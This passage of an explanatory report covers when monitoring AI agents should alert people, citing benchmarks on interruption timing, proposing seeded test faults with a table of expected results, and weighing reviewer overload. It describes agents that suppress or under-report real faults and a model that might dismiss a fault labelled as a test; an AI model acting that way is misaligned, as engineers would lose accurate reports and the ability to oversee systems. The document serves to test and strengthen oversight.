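An agent that notices a problem also has to decide whether and when to tell someone. Pare-Bench (Maldaner et al.) uses 143 scenarios to test whether agents step in at the right moment for a simulated user. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) tests agents' memory of how a user prefers to interact with them. The Gaia2 benchmark includes tasks that depend on timing. The best model, Claude 4 Sonnet, completed 8.5% of these and GPT-5 completed none, but both models date from 2025.

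*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a fixed budget of interruptions for each task. It measures the burden on the user as well as the number of interruptions, and checks this measure against people's own judgements of burden. This is better than only counting messages, since a question that takes ten minutes to answer burdens the user more than a one-line notice.

*When2Talk* (2026) compared ways for an AI agent in a car to time its messages. Delaying a message made the agent less disruptive and its behaviour more appropriate, while the message remained about as useful. Staying silent also reduced interruptions in all three situations tested, but was more appropriate in only one, a mild slowdown. Silence is probably harder to justify for a server, because an engineer can't see a certificate expire the way a passenger can feel a car slow down.

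The paper recommends that an agent hold a message until a better moment and check that it is still relevant before delivering it. OpenClaw instead skips its monitoring checks outside the hours that the user sets, so a fault that begins at midnight and clears by six may go undetected. An agent that kept checking overnight could hold minor reports until morning and still wake someone for a serious one.

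Research on when agents should stay silent is at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* calls the question of when an agent should act unprompted "barely studied". *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) finds that earlier surveys offer no agreed measures of timing or of the risks of silence. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) recommends that developers report how often their agent chose to stay silent if they claim it is proactive. Lens's records would make these silences easy to count.

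### Seeded test faults

None of these evaluations tested whether an agent reports that a known problem has got worse. A company can test this itself with *seeded faults*, problems it creates on purpose to see whether the monitor reports them. *Design Useful Computer Agent Heartbeats*, a guide from Vida, which sells such agents, recommends a simple version in which the user runs the agent under normal conditions, with a known issue and under inconclusive conditions, then reads the record of what it checked and why it did or didn't send an alert.

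The company first has to decide what the correct result is. Vida advises alerting people when a real issue remains unresolved, while Lens suppresses repeats. A test based on the problems traced above could look like this:

| Seeded fault | Correct result | Error that the test would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate stays expired for a week | An alert, then reminders at the agreed interval | The agent mentions a standing fault only once |
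| A score falls by 0.4 points at each check | An alert before the loss exceeds an agreed limit | The reference point moves with the score |
| An eleventh fault joins ten known ones | An alert that names the new fault | The model treats the report as a repeat |
| A fault clears and returns on the same day | A second alert | Exact matching suppresses the relapse |
| The agent restarts during a standing fault | No claim that the fault is new | The agent has lost its memory |

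A single success proves little, because a model's answers can vary. If an agent reports all of 20 independent seeded faults, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It would have to report 59 out of 59 to bring that limit below 5%. The suppression step alone is easy to test this many times, because a tester can run stored pairs of reports through the small model without touching a real server. Running the same pair several times would also show how consistent the model is.

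A few faults should go all the way to the engineer's phone, to test delivery as well. The tester should create them on spare equipment and give them ordinary names, because a model that reads a name like "test-certificate" in a report might dismiss the fault.

### Limits on what reviewers can handle

Seeded faults test only for errors that somebody has thought of, so a person also needs to read some of the suppressed reports. Reading all of them would defeat the purpose of suppression. Twenty agents that check every two hours write up to 240 reports a day, which would take four hours to read at a minute each. A random sample of 5% takes 12 minutes. If 1% of the suppressed reports hide a real problem, the sample will contain one about every eight days. Sampling at this rate is too slow to catch an urgent fault, but it can show that the suppression step needs attention.

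The number of alerts sent also has to match what people can handle. Ndichu and colleagues report that overloaded security analysts resort to blanket suppression rules, which leave gaps that attackers can exploit. For systems that rank alerts, they recommend judging the quality of the first *k* alerts, where *k* is the number analysts can handle in a day. For filters, they recommend measuring how much the queue shrinks at a fixed rate of missed attacks. Fixing that rate prevents a filter from looking better merely because it discards more alerts.

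Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who repeatedly approve an agent's requests stop paying close attention to them, and that people who rarely need to step in gradually lose the skill and awareness to do so. If they are right, an engineer whose monitor is nearly always silent gets little practice with the system before a serious fault. Seeded faults would provide some of that practice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skills, but their position paper doesn't test these measures.

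Adding agents is much easier than adding reviewers. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways groups of agents can fail. A company that limits an engineer to ten alerts a day therefore needs a rule for the eleventh. If the software drops it, the limit becomes another form of suppression. The software could instead send urgent alerts to a second person and keep the rest in a list with their start dates. If the oldest alert in that list keeps getting older, the company needs more reviewers or fewer alerts.
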